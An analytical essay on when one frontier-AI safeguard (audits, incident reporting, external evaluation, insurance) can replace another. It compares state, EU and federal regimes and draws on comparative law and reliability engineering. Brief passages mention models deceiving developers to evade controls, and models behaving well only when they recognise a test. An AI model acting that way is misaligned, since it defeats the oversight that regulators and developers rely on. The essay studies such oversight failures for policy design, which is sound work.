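# Functional equivalence in AI governance: when one safeguard can replace another

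## The safety jobs in frontier AI oversight and the mechanisms used for them

In AI governance, functional equivalence is the idea that two different safeguards can do the same safety job, so a developer that has one could do without the other. This matters in practice because governments have started to regulate the most powerful AI systems and have not all chosen the same safeguards. California requires developers to report serious incidents to a state office but does not require an audit. Illinois will require both from 2028. If incident reports do the same job as an audit, the Illinois audit requirement will add cost without benefit; otherwise, California has a gap unless something else in its law fills it.

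*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks; the language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition includes models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to have dangerous capabilities.

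Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is too loose for a statute. Legislators needed something they could measure and chose computing power. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. All three states define the catastrophe they want to prevent as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by one of a few routes such as weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from human control.

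### The mechanisms

In an *audit*, someone independent of the work systematically checks a developer's practices or claims against a stated standard. In Illinois, that standard is the statute. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

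In an *external evaluation*, people from outside the company test what the model can do and how it behaves. A company could follow its own safety procedures and pass an audit even though its model had a dangerous capability that the procedures didn't cover. An external evaluator might find that capability without learning whether the company keeps its promises. Lawyers and policy analysts do not always distinguish evaluations from audits, and using the terms interchangeably assumes that the two are equivalent. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by Crowell & Moring, describes the Illinois audit as an examination of model risks and mitigations, whereas the contents that Latham & Watkins list for the audit report mostly concern compliance.

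An *incident report* is an account of a harmful or dangerous event, sent to a body that is meant to act on it or learn from it. Much depends on which events count. Illinois, on Latham & Watkins' summary, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
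- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed, so the duty does not cover most near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

In *internal risk management*, the developer tests its own models, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, adds protections and chooses whether to go ahead. It sets out this process in a safety framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

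*Whistleblower channels* let employees report concerns, inside the company or to an authority, without retaliation. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation.

*Liability* is the duty to pay for harm, which courts enforce after the fact. The new AI statutes barely address it. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, notes that the American and European laws create no new private right to sue, although the risk assessments and incident reports produced under them could serve as evidence in a negligence case. *Insurance* moves part of the cost of liability to an insurer, who charges a premium and may attach conditions to the cover. Under *licensing*, a developer needs an authority's permission before it deploys or even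 trains a model. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as an option in 2023, but none of the regimes compared below has adopted it.

### Three jobs for any system of risk regulation

Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, in *The Government of Risk* (2001), applied a simple scheme from control theory to regulation, in which any system that keeps a risk within bounds has to gather information, set standards and change behaviour. These three jobs are safety functions, and each of the mechanisms above performs one or more of them. A thermostat, for example, needs a thermometer, a chosen temperature and a switch for the boiler, and it is useless if any of them is missing. Anderljung and colleagues divided frontier AI regulation in much the same way, into setting standards, giving regulators visibility through registration and reporting, and securing compliance.

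Most of the mechanisms now in favour gather information. Incident reports provide it after something has gone wrong, external evaluations can provide it before release, and whistleblowers provide it whenever they decide to speak. An audit also provides information, though mainly about the company's conduct, and in Illinois only once a year. In California and Illinois, large developers also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use (quarterly, by default, in Illinois). The state receives these summaries even when there has been no incident, so they cover a little of what an auditor would, although the developer writes them.

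Standards come from statutes, from licence conditions where licensing exists, and to a surprising extent from the developers. The three state laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, and the Illinois act also requires the developer to comply with it. An Illinois auditor will therefore partly measure a company against promises the company drafted. The act specifies the topics the framework must address, including risk thresholds, mitigations and the security of unreleased weights, but largely lets the developer decide how ambitious the framework is.

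Liability, insurance, licensing and fines mainly do the job of changing behaviour. Internal risk management does some of all three jobs, since the same company runs the tests, writes the thresholds and decides whether to release. It is therefore the most complete mechanism listed, and the one that depends most on one company's good faith.

California's reporting duty shows that a safeguard can provide information without requiring a change in behaviour. Under SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and a note on whether it involved internal use of the model. The office reviews the report and may pass it on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymous, aggregate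 summary each year. The reporting section gives the office no power to order the developer to act differently. Publicity won't put much pressure on the developer either, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

Fines are the obvious mechanism, but they are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. According to Miller and colleagues, the European Union's fines for models of this class can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

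### What five regimes require

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three American statutes as built on the same core template. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature has since amended, takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois adds an independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws.

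Companies sign the EU Code of Practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter, as summarized in the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to place their models in risk tiers, leave a safety margin for what their tests may have missed, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

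President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord contains no technical standard for the auditor to apply. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

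*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest comparison on the role of outside evaluators and the European deadlines. What follows describes the position in October 2026.

| Regime | Audit | External evaluation | Incident reporting | Published safety framework | Legal force | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Optional; developer describes its use of third parties | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, for large developers | Binding since 1 January 2026; penalties up to $1 million | Counsel Stack; Latham & Watkins |
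| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | Optional; developer describes its use of third parties | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent risk | Yes, for large developers | Binding from 1 January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Latham & Watkins; CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly and independent, for large developers, from 1 January 2028 | No separate duty to commission one; developer discloses evaluators' involvement | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent risk | Yes, for large developers, from 1 January 2028 | Binding in stages from 1 January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Latham & Watkins |
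| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Internal; signatory reviews its framework at least yearly | Yes, unless a similarly safe model exists or the company can't find adequate experts | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Full text to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | CSIS; artificialintelligenceact.eu |
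| White House accord | Yes, or an external evaluation | Yes, or an audit | None among its four layers | None among its four layers | Voluntary; no penalties and no supervising agency | National Law Review |

Sources disagree on one entry, the normal deadline in Illinois. CSIS gives 15 days, the same as California's, while Latham & Watkins and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) give 72 hours. The later accounts are probably more reliable, because CSIS's analysis stops in June, before the governor signed the bill.

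The 72-hour deadline is not necessarily stricter than the 15-day one, because they start from different events. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and no one is physically harmed. For a signatory of the EU Code, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' summary of the definition, the theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply. A mechanism's coverage is the set of dangers it can detect, and a short deadline does not help with events outside that set.

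### Similar aims, different tools

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including all of those above except the accord, and found four measures in every one: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Europe's list of harms is wider, including violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out. But the regimes have much the same aim on their central concern, that a powerful model could contribute to a catastrophe.

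These frameworks differ on who, if anyone, checks the developer from outside. California and New York rely on disclosure and incident reports. Illinois adds an outside check on the company. The EU Code relies mainly on outside testing of the model, and the accord lets each company choose an auditor or an evaluator, as if the choice made little difference.

CSIS's legislative history gives little sign that these choices reflected a judgement about which tools can replace which. The first version of the RAISE Act required an outside check, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the text that the governor signed. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. CSIS treats both episodes as signs of how fragile such duties are when industry objects, and does not mention any finding that incident reports had made the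 outside check redundant. The European provision was also contested. Companies argued that it went beyond the AI Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework". California's lack of an audit and the survival of the one in Illinois are therefore both weak evidence about whether a state needs one.

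Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), report that California has since passed laws to create a validation process for AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that includes independent third-party evaluation. A federal statute would make it hard to delay deciding what counts as equivalent. California and Illinois already allow a developer to follow designated federal rules in place of state ones if the federal rules are "substantially equivalent", and a state agency will have to decide what that phrase means.

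## What it means for two mechanisms to serve the same function

The idea of functional equivalence began in sociology. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, first published in 1949, Robert K. Merton argued that even when a society needs a certain job done, more than one institution may be able to do it. He called these institutions functional alternatives or functional equivalents. He was responding to sociologists who assumed that every institution in a society is indispensable to it. In *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, the legal scholar Ralf Michaels (2006) describes how the sociologist Niklas Luhmann later developed the idea into a method. Luhmann explained an institution as one possible response to a problem and compared it with the other responses the society could have chosen.

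The philosopher Carl Hempel examined the logic in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). The argument he criticised runs roughly like this:

1. A system is working properly.
2. It can work properly only if a certain condition holds.
3. A certain part, if present, would make the condition hold.
4. Therefore the system has that part.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else could be making the condition hold. A living patient needs circulating blood, and a beating heart would circulate it, but during heart surgery a machine circulates it instead. It follows only that the system has at least one thing that does the job. People make the same mistake if they argue that AI safety requires audits because somebody has to find the flaws and auditors find flaws. Hempel's criticism doesn't show that any particular replacement would work, though. Whether incident reports would also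 find the flaws is a factual question.

A comparative lawyer who looks for the English trust in a civil-law country may not find one, although the country probably has other ways to do what trusts do. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, whose textbook became the standard reference, therefore compared laws by the problems they solve. For example, in some countries ownership passes as soon as the parties agree, and in others only once possession has changed hands. Although these rules look opposed, Michaels reports that they lead to remarkably similar answers in specific disputes.

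Zweigert also told researchers to presume that they would find an equivalent. If they found none, they were to check whether they had asked the question in purely functional terms and searched widely enough. Michaels thinks this may be the most criticized statement in the history of comparative law. One complaint is that researchers should try to disprove a hypothesis, whereas Zweigert told them to keep looking until they confirmed it. The same habit would be risky in AI policy, because a legislator who presumes that California must have something that does an audit's job will eventually find something to cite, whether or not it does that job.

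Michaels defends the much narrower claim that two institutions are equivalent when they are similar in one function, though they may differ in every other respect. Tort law (which lets victims sue whoever injured them) and insurance can both compensate accident victims, so on his account they are equivalent for compensation. They still differ in how well they deter carelessness and in how much litigation they produce.

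### A definition with four parameters

That suggests a definition in which the function is explicit, along with three other things that people tend to leave out:

*Mechanisms A and B are equivalent for function F, over cases C, to standard S, under conditions K, if each of them performs F at least as well as S requires, across C, whenever K holds.*

Comparative lawyers often do without S because they want to understand foreign law, and for that it can be enough that two institutions respond to the same problem. Michaels observes that many comparative studies list similarities and differences but then lack criteria for judging which law is better. A regulator about to drop a safeguard needs to know that the remaining one does the job well enough, so the definition has to include S.

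A simplified example shows how much depends on each parameter. Suppose a state requires a yearly audit, in which an auditor reviews a developer's security records and reports to the state. The state also requires the developer to report, within days, any theft of model weights that leads to death or injury.

| Parameter changed | The claim | Which mechanism does the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | The state learns of thefts that led to death or injury, within a year, if the developer has noticed them and is honest | Both |
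| Function | The state learns whether the developer follows its own security plan | Only the audit, because a developer can neglect its plan for years before anyone steals anything |
| Cases | The state learns of all thefts, harmful or not | Only the audit, because the duty doesn't cover harmless thefts |
| Standard | The state learns within a week | Only the reporting duty |
| Conditions | The developer hasn't noticed the theft | Possibly the audit, if the auditor spots it in the access records |

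The original claim is true, and a lobbyist could quote it accurately in a campaign to abolish the audit. But it would be a poor reason to abolish the audit, because the reporting duty can't do the audit's job if any one of three parameters changes.

Once the standard changes so that the state needs to know within a week, the audit can no longer replace the report. Equivalence is symmetrical by definition, but replacement often works in only one direction. A scheme that lets developers choose freely between two safeguards, as the White House accord does, assumes that either can replace the other.

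Whether two mechanisms are equivalent also depends on the level of S. If one finds 60% of serious defects and another finds 90%, they are equivalent at a standard of 50% but not at 80%. Even two mechanisms that both find 60% may find different defects, in which case dropping either would leave more defects undetected (the next section covers this kind of overlap).

Marino and Lane (2026) come close to specifying all four parameters in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, where they argue that human compliance checks can't keep up with constantly changing AI systems and that software will have to take over. The function is to diagnose whether a system complies with the rules. The cases are all the rules that apply to it, which is why Marino and Lane want the software to have complete information about the system. Their standard includes speed and accuracy, and they worry most that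 the software will pass a system that breaks the rules, so that nobody repairs it. The conditions are that the information is current and that the software can verify what untrusted suppliers provide. They acknowledge that this kind of verification is still an open problem. It could determine whether the replacement works, because a program might outperform human inspectors in a trial with truthful inputs but do worse than they would at a company that conceals violations.

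### How broadly to describe the function

Whether two mechanisms count as equivalent depends on how F is described, so people can get the answer they want by choosing the description. Audits, incident reports, insurance and even extra time off for tired engineers all serve the function "reduce risk", but only a reporting duty with a 15-day deadline serves the function "deliver a report within 15 days". This gives a developer that wants to avoid an audit a reason to describe F broadly, and a firm that sells audits a reason to describe it narrowly.

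Comparative lawyers have the same difficulty. Michaels complains that lists of society's needs tend to be too abstract. "Stability", for example, is of little help in comparing consumer laws. Other problems are too specific, such as protecting shareholders, which doesn't arise in a country without capital markets. He advises researchers to move between levels of generality. If a specific problem exists in only one system, they look for the more general problem behind it and then for what corresponds to it in other systems.

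One can identify a safeguard's function by starting with a detailed requirement and asking what the detail is for. California requires incident reports within 15 days. If the reason is that other developers may have the same weakness and need to fix it before an attacker tries again, then the function is to warn them in time. An automatic alert shared between companies might do that as well as a report to the state, or better, but a yearly audit couldn't. Defining the function as "improve security" would be too broad, because a yearly audit would then qualify even though it can't deliver the warning.

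The description of a function should therefore state what somebody needs to be able to do as a result of the mechanism. A new mechanism can then qualify, and the existing one can be found to fail. If the function were described as "deliver a report within 15 days", the existing mechanism would count as a complete success even if California's office received every report on the fourteenth day and never passed on a warning.

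There is still a good case for writing the narrow version into law. An official can quickly check whether a report arrived on time, but experts may disagree for months about whether other developers got adequate warning. A standard that needs interpreting also favors companies with good lawyers. But these are arguments about enforcement, and they show only that a deadline can be a sensible rule. A legislature can keep the deadline while stating its purpose, so that officials can later judge a proposed substitute against that purpose.

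### How trade law dealt with paper

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has a method for deciding whether two mechanisms serve the same function. By the 1990s companies were trading by computer, but many laws still required a document that was "written", "signed" or "original". UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in June 1996 as a template for national legislation. UNCITRAL describes it as the first legislative text to adopt functional equivalence as a principle.

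The drafters considered stretching words like "writing" to cover computer files, as some earlier texts had done. They decided instead to work out what the paper requirement had been for. The United Nations guide to the Model Law gives five examples of what a paper document does:

- everyone can read it
- it stays the same over time
- each party can have a copy of the same data
- a signature can authenticate it
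- public authorities and courts will accept it

The drafters derived criteria from functions like these, and an electronic message that meets the criteria gets the same legal recognition as a paper document that performs the same function. The guide doesn't treat the message as equivalent to paper overall, because a message is different in nature and doesn't necessarily do everything that paper does. The drafters also distinguished between levels of requirement, since a law that requires only writing is less strict than one that requires a signed original. And they didn't want electronic traders to face stricter security standards than people who used paper.

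One provision of the Model Law covers documents that transfer rights to goods in transit. Whoever holds the original can claim the cargo. Only one person can hold a paper original, but people can copy a computer file, so the Model Law accepts an electronic version only if a reliable method makes it unique. It also makes a paper version invalid until the parties have stopped using the electronic one, so that two people can't both have a valid claim. Uniqueness is not among the guide's five examples, and it is in tension with one of them, the ability to give every party a copy. Someone who used only those five could have approved a replacement that let a trader sell the same cargo twice.

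In a note on combining its electronic commerce texts into one, UNCITRAL (2026) explains that parties can usually agree to depart from the rules on electronic contracting but generally not from the rules on functional equivalence, particularly where a form requirement is mandatory or involves public policy. The same principle applies to AI governance. A developer and its auditor shouldn't be able to agree between themselves to replace an audit with something cheaper, because the audit is there to benefit other people.

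### The method applied to an audit

An audit requirement plausibly has five purposes: finding defects, verifying the developer's claims, deterring carelessness, reassuring outsiders and leaving a record. Incident reporting, as the American state laws set it up, does only the last of these well. A developer has to write its account within days, while people still remember what happened, and an auditor who arrives months later would struggle to reconstruct as much. But the record covers only reportable incidents and leaves out the weeks in which nothing went visibly wrong.

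Incident reporting partly serves the function of finding defects. Real-world use exposes a model to conditions that no auditor would have planned, so some reports will describe problems that an audit would have missed. But a defect has to cause an incident before it can be reported, and most of the kinds of incident that Illinois recognises involve actual harm.

Incident reporting does worst at verifying claims. If a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then skips the test, it has nothing to report, because none of the incident definitions covers a skipped test. An incident can prove a claim false, for example if thieves steal weights that the developer had called secure, but a year without incidents is very weak evidence that the developer's claims were true.

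Audits and reporting duties may both discourage carelessness, but for different reasons. An auditor can catch a careless developer before anything has gone wrong. Under a reporting duty, the same developer has nothing to disclose until an incident occurs, and it then writes the report itself. The strength of both effects depends on penalties and the chance of detection, which later sections examine.

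A clean audit gives outsiders some reason for confidence if they trust the auditor. Incident reports give them little, because an absence of reports could mean that the developer is safe, that it failed to notice its incidents or that it didn't report them. California publishes only an anonymous yearly summary of the reports, so the public couldn't use it to judge a particular company.

A broader kind of reporting would do better. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting that would raise awareness of risks, encourage developers to adopt safer practices and let regulators see enough to respond. According to the paper, it should also help outside experts verify what developers say about safety, which is one of the audit's purposes. Besides incidents, developers would report the results of internal and external safety tests,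 evidence of dangerous capabilities, near misses, and descriptions of their security and auditing procedures, including occasions when those procedures failed. California's short incident form covers almost none of this. People who disagree about whether "reporting" can replace audits may be thinking of these two different kinds of reporting.

Even the broader version can miss incidents, because the developer still writes the reports. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, a government that receives a worrying report can ask for more information or run further tests, possibly with independent auditors. A state could look for unreported incidents by sending someone to check the developer's records. Reporting would then come much closer to verifying claims, but the state would in effect have brought back a small audit.

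### Who chooses the functions

One objection is that the result depends on a list of purposes that somebody chose. If the only purpose listed were leaving a record, incident reporting would look like a good replacement for an audit. A developer might remove "reassuring outsiders" as public relations, and an auditor might add "teaching staff good habits".

Michaels concedes that in comparative law, no neutral observation settles whether tort law exists to deter wrongdoing, compensate victims or express a society's values. He also accepts that reasoning about function is circular, since researchers identify a problem by looking at the institutions that respond to it and then explain the institutions by the problem. He considers this harmless because comparative lawyers offer one interpretation among several and don't claim to have discovered a fact of nature.

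That answer is less comfortable in regulation, where a state may switch off a safeguard because of the interpretation. A better reply is that the choice belongs to the legislature, which can make it in public. If a statute says that an audit's purpose is to verify the developer's claims, an official later considering a replacement can't quietly judge it by an easier standard. The choice remains political, but voters and courts can see it. Once the list of functions is fixed, whether a mechanism performs them is a matter of fact. For example, a skipped safety test goes unreported under the Illinois definitions, whatever anyone thinks the law is for.

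Writing the purposes down also reveals disagreements that a vague aim would hide. Neel Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, assessed proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warned that regulatory tools often don't match the harms they are meant to address, and that making a proposal more concrete exposes more conflicts between its aims. An audit could easily run into such a conflict, because the detailed public report that would most reassure outsiders about how a company protects its model weights would also help someone steal them.

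### What a replacement might lose

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a mechanism may do useful things that nobody intended, and these won't be on any list of its functions. Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, called intended and recognised effects manifest functions, and unintended and unrecognised ones latent functions. His example was the Hopi rain ceremony, which doesn't produce rain but brings the scattered members of a group together and may strengthen their sense of belonging. A reformer who replaced the ceremony with an irrigation system would serve the manifest function better but could lose the latent one without noticing.

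Merton's industrial example is closer to an audit. Researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works spent about two and a half years studying whether better lighting made workers more productive. Output rose when they increased the light, when they reduced it, and in the control group, where they left it unchanged. They only later studied how the experiment itself was affecting the workers' relations and self-image. An AI audit might have similar effects. Its most useful effect may be that engineers finally write down how the system works in the month before the auditor arrives, or that a safety team gains a reason to insist on things. Nobody has shown this for frontier AI developers, but anyone who counted only the defects in the auditor's report could easily miss it.

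People can protect a latent function only if they discover it in time. The Model Law did something like this when it made uniqueness, which paper had provided automatically, an explicit criterion. But as Michaels points out, a legislature can't take account of latent functions in advance, because they are latent.

Trying to list everything can turn a comparison of two mechanisms into a comparison of entire legal systems. Michaels compares how New Zealand and England deal with car accidents. New Zealand's insurance scheme arguably compensates victims at lower cost, while English tort law arguably gives drivers a better reason to be careful. But New Zealand can also deter bad driving through criminal law, which costs money and fills up the courts, so the comparison has to include those burdens too. A full comparison of California with Illinois would expand in the same way, because whistleblower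 rules, fines and the developers' own summaries of risk might each do a little of what the audit does.

An existing mechanism may also have unknown effects that are harmful. An audit, for example, may unintentionally encourage developers to write documents to please the auditor, and a replacement might end that habit. Merton rejected the assumption that every institution has a useful function and thought research should settle the question case by case. Latent functions are therefore a weak reason never to replace anything, but a better reason to run the old and new mechanisms side by side for a while before dropping one. Illinois will be able to do this once its audits begin. The state could count how many of the auditors' findings had already reached it in incident reports, and ask developers what they changed before the auditor came.

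## Substitutes, complements and backups

An audit and a reporting duty may each be good enough alone and still be worth having together. To see when, it helps to measure safeguards by how much they reduce expected harm, which is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Let v(A) be the reduction when mechanism A is the only one in place, and v(A and B) the reduction when both are in place. A and B are *substitutes* if v(A and B) is less than v(A) + v(B), and *complements* if it is more.

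A substitute adds less when the other mechanism is already in place than it would alone, but it may still add a lot. Suppose an audit alone would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, a reporting duty alone would prevent $40 million, and the two together would prevent $70 million. They are substitutes because their combined effect is less than $90 million, the sum of their separate effects. But for a state that already has the audit, the reporting duty prevents another $20 million of expected harm a year, and the state should keep it if it costs less than that. Showing that two safeguards overlap therefore doesn't show that either is redundant.

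Complements usually do different jobs. Suppose incident reports reveal half of all dangerous defects, but the office that receives them can't order repairs and developers don't make any voluntarily. The reports then prevent no harm. The power to order repairs would also prevent no harm if the office never learned of any defects. An office with both the reports and the power could get half of the dangerous defects repaired.

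Two safeguards can be substitutes in one respect and complements in another. Audits and incident reports are partial substitutes because they find some of the same defects. But if the prospect of an audit makes developers report more honestly, it also makes the reports more useful. A later section uses an incentive model to show when this happens.

### Overlap in coverage

Suppose one mechanism finds 50% of defects and another finds 40%. Assume that all defects are equally harmful and that developers fix every defect found. The benefit of having both mechanisms then depends on how many defects both of them find.

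| Overlap between the finds | Found by the two together | Added by the second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| All the second's finds are among the first's | 50% | Nothing |
| The finds are independent | 70% | 20 percentage points |
| The finds never overlap | 90% | 40 percentage points |

"Independent" means that the second mechanism is just as likely to find a defect the first missed as one the first caught. The first mechanism misses half of the defects, and the second catches 40% of that half, which adds 20 percentage points. In the bottom row, the combined value equals the sum of the separate values, so the mechanisms are neither substitutes nor complements. Maor and Howlett, who write about mixes of policy instruments, call this effect additive.

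The detection rates are the same in every row, so an official can't use them to work out which row applies. Similarly, the two mechanisms in the previous section each find 60% of defects, but together they might find 60%, 84% if they are independent, or all of them. An official who dropped one because the rates matched might lose nothing, or two-fifths of the defects the pair had been finding. Equal detection rates therefore don't show that two mechanisms are equivalent. The official needs to know which defects each one found, and the next section describes hospitals where researchers made that comparison.

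Detection rates also weight all defects equally. If one defect in a hundred accounts for half of the expected harm, a mechanism that finds only that defect has a detection rate of 1% but prevents half of the harm. Frontier AI laws mainly address rare catastrophes, so comparing mechanisms by how many defects they find could easily favour the wrong one.

### Backups and shared causes

A *backup* covers the same cases as another mechanism, in case that mechanism fails. Suppose a company has an automatic alarm for theft of model weights, and a security team that separately reviews the access records. Either can detect any theft, but each misses 10% of thefts. If the failures are independent, both will miss the same theft 1% of the time.

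Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several safeguards at once. Their simplest way of allowing for it is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other. Suppose beta is one fifth in the theft example:

1. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a fifth of that is 2%. On those occasions both fail.
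2. The other 8% of each safeguard's failures are independent, so they coincide 8% × 8% = 0.64% of the time.
3. Both safeguards therefore fail about 2.6% of the time.

That is more than two and a half times the figure for independent failures, and most of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would only lower the total to about 2.05%. The company would do better to keep two safeguards and halve the share of failures with a common cause, which would lower the total to about 1.8%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the protection of particle accelerators, states more generally that when safeguards are individually reliable, even a small common cause can account for most of their joint failures. It recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies and power sources.

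Backups are rather extreme substitutes by the definition above. If a theft would cost $100 million, the first safeguard prevents $90 million of expected loss and the second prevents only another $9 million, even when their failures are independent. The second reduces the chance that a theft goes undetected from one in ten to one in a hundred, but in most years it would catch nothing that the first had missed, so a cost-cutting review might recommend abolishing it.

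AI oversight safeguards can fail together for at least three obvious reasons. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit of an AI agent on all three: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor's tools share with the system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

If a developer's logs are wrong, an auditor who reads them and an engineer who writes an incident report from them will both be wrong. To address this, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose tamper-evident records that outsiders witness. They admit that this can't make a record complete, because an authentic log may cover only part of what happened.

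Two safeguards can also fail together because the developer pays for both. It may choose lenient firms for its audit and its external evaluation, and two clean reports would then be weaker evidence than they look. Illinois bars payments that depend on the audit's result, which removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor may still be lenient because it wants to be hired again.

The third cause is particular to AI. Companies increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if one model writes, defends and tests the same software, it may introduce a flaw as the builder, overlook it as the defender and fail to test for it. Using a model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Bauer's *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that, on one dataset,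 models agreed with each other 60% of the time when both were wrong. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If this pattern persists, AI checkers will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but the models they check will share a growing proportion of those mistakes.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that the problem extends to liability. A client can usually collect damages only by proving that the work was faulty. If the client checks the work with the same model that produced it, the errors that the model can't recognise will be the hardest to prove. For those errors, liability would fail along with the check it appears to back up.

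Safeguards can also fail together without sharing anything, because some cases are hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also be a hard case, because it might deceive both the developer's testers and an unconnected outside evaluator.

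Commercial pressure could also make safeguards fail together when they have little in common technically. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which they might fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less capable product. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions, though the overlap varies notably. In their example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns training techniques, but a developer in a hurry could also neglect its internal tests, security and incident reports all at once.

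### How engineers divide a safety function

Industrial engineers regularly divide one safety function among several mechanisms. In layers of protection analysis, a method common in the chemical industry, they estimate how often a given problem will occur, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed.

Suppose a reactor's cooling fails about once in ten years, and the reactor could burst when it does. An operator should respond to an alarm but fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. All three fail together about once in 10,000 years. If the company will tolerate a burst only once in 500,000 years, it needs another layer, perhaps an automatic shutdown, that fails no more than one time in fifty.

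IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems such as this shutdown. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how reliable they must be. For functions that operate only occasionally, the lowest level allows between one failure in ten demands and one in 100, and the highest allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The shutdown would need to meet the stricter end of the lowest level.

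The multiplication works only if the layers are independent, so engineers don't count a layer that relies on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. If the alarm uses the same sensor that controls the cooling, and that sensor breaks, the alarm may never sound. The same rule would disqualify some AI safeguards. A developer's own incident report is not an independent layer when the danger is that the developer conceals its problems, though it could still count as one against an engineer's honest mistake.

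The same calculation for institutions would need failure rates for internal tests, external evaluations and audits, and nobody knows them. If each failed one time in ten, the calculation would give a one-in-a-thousand chance of all three failing. An engineer can test a relief valve repeatedly and count the failures, but an auditor visits a company once a year, and a clean report could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the auditor missed it.

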